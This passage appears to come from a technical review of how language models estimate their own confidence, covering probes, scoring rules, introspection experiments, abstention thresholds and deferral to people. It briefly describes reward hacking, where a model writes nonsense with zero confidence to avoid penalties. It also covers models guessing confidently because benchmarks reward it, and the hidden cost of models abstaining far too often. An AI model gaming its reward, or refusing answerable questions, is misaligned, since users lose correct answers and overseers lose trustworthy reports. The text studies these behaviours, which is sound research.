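The method's ten samples take ten times the computation of one answer, though a server can run them in parallel. They also make 45 pairs, and the checker has to test each pair in both directions, so it may need up to 90 short checks. Nguyen tried a version that takes much less computation, drawing two samples and counting the words they share. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60, well below that of log-probability. This is unsurprising, since two samples reveal little about the spread and shared words are a poor guide to shared meaning.

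### Asking the model

Asking a model for a numerical estimate takes only a few tokens. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten small open models to estimate their percentage chance of getting a question right before they answered it. The estimates barely predicted the models' real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. Larger models do better, at least when they rate an answer they have just given. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 and two other models, and found that the models' ratings tracked their errors.

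Predicting success on a whole task is harder than rating one answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would pass, although Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

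A yes/no question can give a finer signal than a stated percentage, because a program can read the probabilities of both replies instead of the reply itself. Nguyen's version asks the model whether it is confident that it can answer correctly, and computes

$$c=\frac{p(\text{YES})}{p(\text{YES})+p(\text{NO})}$$

The model has to produce only one token, and it does so before it starts on the answer. However, the score depends on what else is in the prompt. Nguyen found that when the prompt mentioned that a search of a reference collection had found nothing useful, models leaned toward "no" even on questions they could answer from memory. Showing Qwen only close matches, and otherwise giving no sign of a search, raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.60. Including looser matches as well lowered it to 0.51.

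Researchers can also study a model's choices instead of its self-reports. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model can either answer a question or delegate it. The researchers first test which questions the model tends to get wrong. If the model can use an internal representation of its confidence, it should delegate those questions more often than others. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, finds this ability in recent leading models, but the ability varies with the type of question (factual or reasoning) and the format (multiple choice or short answer).

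### Judging its own answer

A model can also assess an answer after writing it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model one of its own proposed answers, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. The results were encouraging. They improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts. The check requires processing the question and answer once more and generating a single token, but any extra attempts must also be sampled.

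Later work found that models are biased when they judge their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models for self-preference, a tendency to favor one's own output more than its quality deserves. Greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse. A system that relied on a biased model to decide when a draft needed more work would stop too early. Even the best models' drafts often need more work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

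Hiding the author's name from a model may not reduce its preference for its own answers. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models to say which model had written a text, and 97.7% of their guesses named the GPT or Claude families. Most of the other models hardly ever named themselves. If models seldom recognize their own writing, self-preference probably arises because the same training that leads a model to write a certain answer also leads it to rate that answer highly. This would affect a true-or-false check of the model's own answer as much as a comparison with someone else's.

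### Probes and scoring rules

A probe takes its reading from the activations directly. In the simplest kind, the activations at one point in the network form a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$, and training finds a list of weights $\mathbf{v}$ that turns them into a confidence:

$$c=\sigma(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Once the network has processed the question, the probe adds a negligible amount of computation, one multiplication per activation. It can also predict a likely failure before the model writes a word. Nguyen cites work by Lugoloobi and colleagues in which such probes predicted success on mathematics and coding problems with an AUROC above 0.7. Most of the effort comes beforehand, since a probe requires labeled examples and access to the network's internals, and each new model needs its own probe.

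The penalty used in training determines what the number will mean. Let $p$ be the real chance that an answer is right. Under the squared error of the Brier score, a report of $c$ has an expected penalty of

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$$

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to $c$ is $2(c-p)$, so the penalty is lowest at $c=p$, and a predictor does best by reporting the true chance. Penalties with this property are called proper scoring rules. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule because its expected value, $p+(1-2p)c$, is linear in $c$. The best report is therefore 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if it is below, so a predictor trained on absolute error would report a 60% chance as 100%.

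Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a score for each, brings in a complication, because the model now chooses the answers that it has to be confident about. With honest confidence, the expected squared penalty is $p(1-p)$. This is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model could avoid every penalty by writing nonsense and reporting a confidence of 0. Giving a point for each right answer removes the incentive. With $y=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value under honest confidence are

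$$R=y-(c-y)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can favor a nonsense answer over a guess. With the same one-point bonus, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while an answer certain to be wrong scores 0 if the model reports a confidence of 0.

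A proper scoring rule gives a predictor the best expected score for reporting its actual confidence, but it doesn't add information about whether an answer is right. A predictor that cannot distinguish between two questions has to assign the same confidence to both.

### What a trained monitor learns

Yax and colleagues used a squared-error penalty to find out which information such a monitor picks up. They worked with multiple-choice questions that the models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, in science, medicine and arithmetic. This allowed them to read the probability of every option from a single run of the network. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option, and its output consistency as

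$$\text{Con}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ the number of options. Consistency is 1 when the model always picks the same option and 0 when it picks at random.

The researchers added a probe and a small set of extra weights to each of the ten models and trained it to predict its own accuracy before answering. They kept whole topics out of training. For example, they trained the medical monitors on subjects such as surgery and pharmacology, then tested them on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. A network can't answer questions while the extra weights are active, so a working system would have to run each question through the network twice, once with the weights to predict accuracy and once without them to answer.

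On the new topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise may come from the change in format, because the lower figure is for confidence numbers that the models wrote and the higher one is for numbers from the probe. They had no perfect baseline because an untrained probe gives arbitrary output.

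Whether the monitor's confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of the model's answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). The monitor was badly overconfident on many questions that the model almost always got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level for four options, although the model scored lower than that on many questions. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

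This example uses invented numbers to show what this means for a controller. Suppose a small model answers three four-option questions about capital cities. It knows the answer to the first, has no idea about the second, and, on the third, firmly but wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

| Question | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
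|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital it knows | 0.94 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Capital it doesn't know | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Australia | 0.02 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

A monitor that tracks consistency assigns the same confidence to the answers to the first and last questions. If a controller sends the least confident case to a person, it sends the question about the unknown capital and accepts the wrong answer, Sydney. More sampling would not help, because about nine in ten answers would be Sydney and semantic entropy would be low. A true-or-false check would not help either if it draws on the same false belief. This kind of error is common enough to matter. Liu and colleagues cite research by Simhi and colleagues that found high-certainty hallucinations across models and tasks.

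Yax and colleagues thought the arithmetic monitors tracked accuracy because their training questions were closer to the test questions. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the training set had easy additions, easy subtractions and harder multiplications. In medicine and science, the test topics were new. The researchers checked this explanation by testing every trained monitor on all the datasets. Monitors trained on arithmetic still tracked accuracy on arithmetic, but they tracked consistency on science and medicine. Monitors trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every dataset.

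The same pattern held for individual questions. The further a question was from the nearest training questions, the more the confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 over 38,581 test questions, each compared with five training sets, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Something else must also affect whether confidence follows consistency or accuracy, and Yax and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

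In training on science and medicine, the monitors also learned to track consistency first. They learned their accuracy on particular training questions only later, and this did not carry over to new topics. The probe sat at the end of the network, where the probabilities of the options are nearly explicit, so it may have been merely copying them. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the work with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. The probe still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy in arithmetic, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it had been copying the probabilities.

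They compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, since the monitor measures how concentrated the model's beliefs are. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, the kind an observer gains by watching someone succeed and fail. Nguyen's question classifier had only third-person knowledge, and it failed on an unfamiliar test in the same way. The comparison also helps explain why, when Kadavath and colleagues earlier trained models to predict whether they knew an answer, the skill transferred only partly to new tasks, with poor calibration.

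Yax and colleagues suspect that the limit is fundamental, because a model has access to its beliefs but not to the truth, and it may hold a false belief from its training data as firmly as a true one. They cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw also followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. They also argue informally that a system that has used some of its storage capacity for knowledge would have to fit a full account of the whole system's limits into the rest. This storage argument rules out only a complete account, and a useful monitor needs much less. The argument from false beliefs is more serious because it implies that a monitor can catch confident errors only with outside help, such as marked examples from the same field or a source that makes different mistakes.

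The experiment covers small models and factual questions. A model that writes out its reasoning has another way to notice an error, since it may run into a contradiction before it reaches a wrong answer. It is unknown whether training on problems that require written reasoning would also teach a model to monitor consistency.

### Access to internal states

The trained probe estimates the spread of a model's possible answers without drawing any samples, which sounds like introspection. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds when they can know them in a way that others can't. For example, people can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behavior. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. For a model to have privileged access to a quantity, an observer who has only the input and output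 texts must be unable to recover it reliably, and the model must be able to access it because its internal states encode it.

Some impressive self-reports fail this test. Language models have a temperature setting that controls how random their choice of tokens is, and one model seemed able to report its own. In a follow-up described by Aoki and colleagues, Song and colleagues asked for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence and varied the temperature. The model generally reported a high temperature after the crazy sentence and a low one after the factual sentence, regardless of the setting. A different model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well.

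Output consistency is a borderline case. An observer can measure it by asking the same question ten times, but not from a single answer. The probe gets this information with a fraction of the computation. That could be enough to count as introspection under another of Song and colleagues' criteria, which requires introspection to be more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same computation or less. This criterion is also more relevant for a system designed to save computation.

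The most direct experiments add a pattern to a model's activations and test whether the model detects it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials without an injection, the standard models never reported one. When the models did detect an injection, they reported it at the start of the reply, before they could have inferred the concept from their own words.

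In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation. The model later called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. This is close to what a self-monitor should do, because the model seems to compare its output with an earlier internal state.

Lindsey calls the capacity "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent most of the details they add about an injection, such as how it feels. Scientific American gives an example of invention from arithmetic. When asked how it had solved an equation, Claude described the textbook method, which did not match what had happened inside the network.

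Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even the successful detections show less than they seem to. In Lindsey's design, an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting only that something is unusual. They added a "gaslight" condition, which uses the prompt to push the model toward a concept without an injection. Four open models often reported an injection in this condition too, even after instructions to distinguish prompting from injection.

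*Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that a strange prompt also changes the internal states, so the models may detect the change but be confused about its source. In the same paper, however, injecting a concept shifted answers to confusing yes/no questions by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the apparent detection may be a general push toward "yes". The paper still found that the answers carried information about the particular concept, which neither that push nor noise would explain.

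*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how a network responds internally to an injected concept. The concept activates features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress later features that otherwise promote the reply "no". The model's report therefore has an internal cause, at least in this artificial setting. Lindsey had suggested a similar mechanism, one that responds when activations deviate from their expected values in a given context.

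Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own representations, not just that its activations caused its report. They note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size, without any self-understanding. This distinction is important for the philosophy of introspection, but a controller could still use the simple rule well if it printed the message when the model was about to make a mistake.

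These experiments test whether a model reports a known disturbance that researchers have injected. They don't test whether it can detect its own false beliefs. If a model firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the network processes that belief exactly as it processes its true ones, so an anomaly detector would have nothing unusual to detect.

### Neurofeedback

Metacognitive control would require models to change their internal states as well as report them. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested both with a method adapted from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. They showed a model sentences with labels that a classifier had computed from the model's activations. The model could then predict the labels of new sentences and write sentences that the classifier would give a requested label.

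Singh and colleagues repeated the prediction test and found that the model could succeed without information about its activations. Many labels reflected the sentences' meaning, such as whether they described something immoral. When the researchers shuffled the labels before training the classifier, so that it picked out an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. In another version, the labels came from principal components, the main directions in which the activations vary. Simple probes on the word representations, before the network processed them, did at least as well as the model in that version.

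They found a similar result on a test in which models predict how strongly a remembered fact competes with a contradictory claim in the prompt. Probes given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models' published scores.

Aoki and colleagues redesigned the control test to rule out such shortcuts. A model must write the same neutral sentence on every turn. After each turn, it receives a score from 0 to 100 based on its activations, such as how positive a classifier judges them to be. In the prompt, the researchers tell it only that the goal is to maximize the score. Because the words never change, the model can succeed only by changing its activations. The researchers ran 50 turns per sentence on four open models. One group of sessions rewarded positive activations, another rewarded negative ones, and a third gave random scores.

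If the models could control their activations, the activations should have moved in opposite directions under the two real scores. On the sentiment test, middle-layer activations became more positive in all three groups, including the one with random scores. Some other differences were statistically significant, but they were small and did not hold across models and datasets. The classifiers were right only 73% of the time on average, so the scores were noisy, and models might learn more from training than from 50 turns of conversation. Even so, the result removes much of the support for the earlier claim.

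Lindsey found that models can change their activations when the prompt names the target. A model represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while writing an unrelated sentence than when told not to, and both instructions produced a stronger representation than usual. Anyone who reads the prompt also knows the target, so this does not involve privileged access. The result suggests that instructions can steer some internal processing without changing the text.

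### What models believe about themselves

A system that allocates its own effort also needs a general idea of what it can do. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments run in December 2026 on the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without the system prompt that normally tells a model its name. The models identified their family, such as Claude, but did not know their version or whether they were a large or small model within that family. Recent models underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results.

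Variengien then gave models web access and the chance to test themselves with code. They barely changed their estimates, and most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and assuming that they must be a model released after that date. Variengien attributes this to models learning about their own abilities mainly from texts about earlier models, and hardly at all from their own experience of solving difficult problems in training. If so, their self-knowledge will be out of date whenever progress is fast. It would also be third-person knowledge in the sense of Yax and colleagues, but about earlier models rather than the model itself.

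Models can also underestimate their knowledge of single facts. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the United States, such as month-end stock prices and Federal Reserve decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% of them correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know. If these figures all describe the same set of answers, nearly everything it claimed to know was right. Its claims would then separate right answers from wrong ones respectably, with an AUROC of about 0.75, but would be very poorly calibrated. A program that discarded every answer GPT-5 said it did not know would lose half of the right answers.

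Nie also told the models to answer as of a past date. Most of their claims to know the facts disappeared, but their answers were just as accurate as before, so the models were still using knowledge they no longer claimed to have.

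## Declining to answer and deferring to someone else

A system that abstains (declines to answer) or defers (passes the case to a person, a tool or another model) gives up some right answers to avoid wrong ones. The loss can be large, as it would be for GPT-5 on Nie's questions, and whether it is justified depends on how much harm the wrong answers would have done. The usual rule for when to abstain goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analyzed the tradeoff between errors and rejections in pattern recognition.

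### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-c(1-p)=(1+c)\,p-c$$

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0, which means

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 for $c=3$ and 0.9 for $c=9$. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making.

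Someone has to set $c$ by deciding how bad a mistake would be, and this varies from one question to the next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They also show that a reward for abstaining can replace the penalty for errors. If a test gives 75% credit for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer, a test-taker should guess only when more than 75% sure, which is the same threshold as with a penalty of 3 points.

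### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all cases}},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answered}}$$

Each confidence threshold gives a pair of values, coverage and selective risk. Lowering the threshold traces a curve along which coverage grows and selective risk usually grows too.

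Suppose a system with well-calibrated confidence is given 1,000 questions, and its confidence is 0.95 on 500 of them, 0.70 on 300 and 0.30 on 200.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=3$ | $c=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 25.5% | 745 | 490 | −20 | −1,550 |
| Confidence of 0.70 or more | 80% | 14.4% | 685 | 570 | 340 | −350 |
| Confidence of 0.95 | 50% | 5% | 475 | 450 | 400 | 250 |

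With $c=3$, answering everything produces 745 right answers and 255 wrong ones, for a score of 745 − 765 = −20. The threshold is 0.75, so under Chow's rule the system answers only the first 500 questions and scores 400. Answering a question at 0.70 would lose 0.2 points on average, even though the system would probably get it right. With $c=1$, the questions at 0.70 are worth answering, and with $c=0$, the questions at 0.30 are too.

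A monitor's discrimination determines the shape of the curve, and its calibration determines where on the curve the system ends up. If the system reported 0.745 on every question, it would have no discrimination. It could then reach 50% coverage only by picking questions at random, and its selective risk would stay at 25.5%. If it separated the three groups as before but reported 0.80 for the middle one, it would answer 800 questions under Chow's rule with $c=3$ and score 340 instead of 400. Recalibration would recover those 60 points.

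### What conformal prediction guarantees

Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is correct, but a system may have only a rough confidence score. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers, guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even when the score is poor.

For multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction works as follows. A researcher takes 99 questions with known answers that were not used to train the model, and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new question, the method scores each option the same way and keeps every option at or below the threshold.

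If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option stays in the set. For $n$ marked questions and an allowed failure rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, and the guarantee is

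$$P\bigl(\text{the set contains the right answer}\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

A model that gave every option the same probability would also satisfy the guarantee, because every set would contain all the options. The guarantee holds for any monitor, but only a monitor with good discrimination makes the sets small enough to use.

A natural policy is to answer when the set contains a single option and defer when it contains more. But the guarantee is an average over all questions, not just those the system answers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 questions get single-option sets, and all the larger sets contain the right answer. The 100 failures that the guarantee allows could then all be among the 500 answered questions, for a selective risk of 20%. The average can also hide a weak area, since 93% on 900 common diseases and 63% on 100 rare ones still average 90%. Related methods set the abstention threshold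 directly, to limit the share of all questions answered wrongly. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied one such method to language models in 2024.

The argument assumes that the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order, and distribution shift can make that assumption false. Suppose a hospital sets the cutoff on exam questions, then uses the system on patients whose cases are harder. The right answers now tend to have higher scores, and perhaps 30% of them fall above the cutoff instead of 10%. The sets then contain the right answer only 70% of the time. The procedure gives no warning of this, so the hospital would find out only by checking the sets against the right answers for some of the new cases. Nguyen's question classifier failed after a similar shift, from exam questions to trivia.

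### Tests that reward guessing

An accuracy test corresponds to the $c=0$ column of the table. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests help explain why language models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, instead of admitting that they don't know. They prove that abstaining is never the best response on these tests, because it always scores 0 while at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an honest non-answer could still score below a fair response with factual errors on its ten-point scale.

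The same papers explain why there is so much a model has to guess. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Patterns such as spelling recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but abstaining would lower its accuracy score.

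Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini was more accurate, but with a penalty of one point per error, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, which shows that its lower accuracy had come from declining to answer rather than from knowing less.

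A simple method meant to reduce hallucinations was tried on four models from late 2025 and earlier. The model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Score with $c=1$, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

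The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score once wrong answers were penalized. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures imply that it removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions. About a third of the removed answers were right, so by Chow's rule removing them raises the score when the penalty $c$ exceeds roughly one half. The check also requires a second answer and a comparison, which at least doubles the computation.

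To correct the incentive, Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary benchmarks state the scoring in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested this with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and in all cases but one the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But the models still overestimated their chances of answering correctly and abstained too little. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below 0 without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

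### Other explanations for guessing

The proof shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under accuracy scoring, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models results from that scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't separate the two experimentally. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve the answer in both cases, but the honest response differs, so a difference in behavior would have to come from something other than knowledge.

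OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on SimpleQA accuracy. This weakens a strong version of the argument, in which leaderboards fully determine what developers build. Some developers have also begun to count errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5.

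Even if every benchmark penalized errors, a model could still learn to sound certain from human feedback. Developers often train models on people's judgments of which response is better, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Whether hallucination is avoidable at all depends on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The two claims are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know." Abstaining can prevent false statements, but the model still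 fails to give the true answer.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, which limits their proposal in practice. Even a model that abstains well when given the penalty has to assume a value for it in ordinary use. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but that ranking holds for every penalty $c$ above 0, so it is consistent with any threshold between 0 and 1.

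### Questions that nobody could answer

Models should abstain from some questions however much they know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which involve unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context or unclear intentions. The datasets also include answerable questions, to catch models that abstain too readily.

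Researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of known unknowns to almost no abstention on a dataset of medical questions with missing information. Model size made little difference, since Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. A small language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are not reliable.

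Most surprisingly, on questions that called for abstaining, two reasoning models did so about 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were made from. The researchers compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their training had improved their accuracy. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite final answer.

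More computation did not help models abstain either. When s1.1 could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, it answered more questions correctly, but its abstention stayed about the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed results. A controller that gives more reasoning time to questions that look hard could therefore worsen abstention on questions that have no answer.

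Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, gives a clue to the cause. Abstention generally improved while the model learned from example responses and then from pairs of responses with one marked as better, except on questions with missing context. It declined in the final stage, when the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut right answers affects how a model handles uncertainty. This decline is more direct evidence for the mechanism that Kalai and colleagues propose than a comparison of leaderboards, because the reward changes the model itself. It does not prove the mechanism, because a shortage of unanswerable examples in the training data could have the same effect.

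The models may still be able to detect unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning traces often expressed uncertainty before the model gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't indicate this in their answers. The effect of reasoning also seems to depend on the model. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested newer models on some of the same questions and found that extended reasoning improved recognition of unanswerable ones on average.

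### Medical questions with no right option

Griot and colleagues (2025) gave language models multiple-choice medical questions that were missing the correct option. According to Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's summary, the models still answered confidently. Griot and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test, called MetaMedQA, with two OpenAI models on 1,373 questions:

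| | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Noticed that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Noticed that the answer was unknown | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The stronger model, gpt-5.5, did so much better that we can no longer flatly claim that language models lack metacognition. But it missed about a third of the questions without a right option and nearly half of those with an unknown answer. Its calibration error over the whole test was small, and a hospital that looked only at that figure could easily feel reassured. Most of the questions had ordinary answers, though, and good calibration on those is weak evidence of good calibration on the unusual ones, where abstention matters most. The model was also highly confident, on average, in its wrong answers.

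The comparison is between a small model and a much larger, newer one, so we can't tell which difference produced the improvement. These results date from May 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Size helped little in AbstentionBench, so it isn't safe to assume that the stronger models abstain better just because they know more.

### The cost of abstaining too often

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how many of the questions that call for abstention a model declines, and how many of its abstentions are appropriate. They needed both measures because a model that declined every question would do perfectly on the first but be useless. The models generally did well on the second measure. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain led them to decline more unanswerable questions without significantly increasing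 unnecessary abstentions.

Counting any expression of uncertainty in the reasoning trace as an abstention worked less well, because more of the abstentions were inappropriate. This was especially true for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Expressions of doubt are little help in choosing which questions to decline if they appear on nearly all of them.

In the 1,000-question example, a system that answers only the questions at 0.95 when $c=1$ scores 450 instead of a possible 570. It loses 120 points through caution, twice the 60 points it loses at $c=3$ by answering the questions at 0.70. Users don't see the right answers that a system withholds, so excessive caution is easier to overlook than false statements. Real models can be far more extreme, as DeepSeek-R1 was in Cacioli's battery.

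A model can decline to give a full answer and still say something useful. Kirichenko and colleagues also count a response as declining if it answers part of the question or explains what is missing. A model could tell the dog's owner to multiply the weight in kilograms by 5 mg, and ask for the weight. This gives the owner most of the benefit of an answer without the risk of an invented one.

### Who receives the deferred cases

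When a system can pass a case on, it has to compare its own answer with the recipient's. Let $q$ be the chance that the recipient gets the case right and $k$ the cost of the handover, in the same points. Deferring has an expected score of $(1+c)q-c-k$, so the system should answer the case itself, rather than defer, only when

$$p>q-\frac{k}{1+c}$$

If $c=3$, the doctor is right 95% of the time and each handover deducts 0.2 points, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.90. The system should then answer a question at 0.85 if the only alternative is silence, but hand it over if this doctor is available. In the 1,000-question example, the system would answer the 500 questions at 0.95 and send the other 500 to the doctor. Each question it sends adds 0.6 points on average, which raises the total from 400 to 700.

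The benefit of deferring depends on the doctor's accuracy on the cases the system sends, not on the doctor's overall accuracy. The system gets only 54% of those 500 questions right, and they are likely to be harder than average for people too. If the doctor is right on 80% of them, deferring gains nothing over abstaining. At 75%, the total falls to 300, and the hospital has paid for 500 consultations and done worse than if the system had abstained. The same calculation applies when the recipient is a larger model. If it learned the same false belief as the smaller one, it will make the same mistake despite the extra computation.

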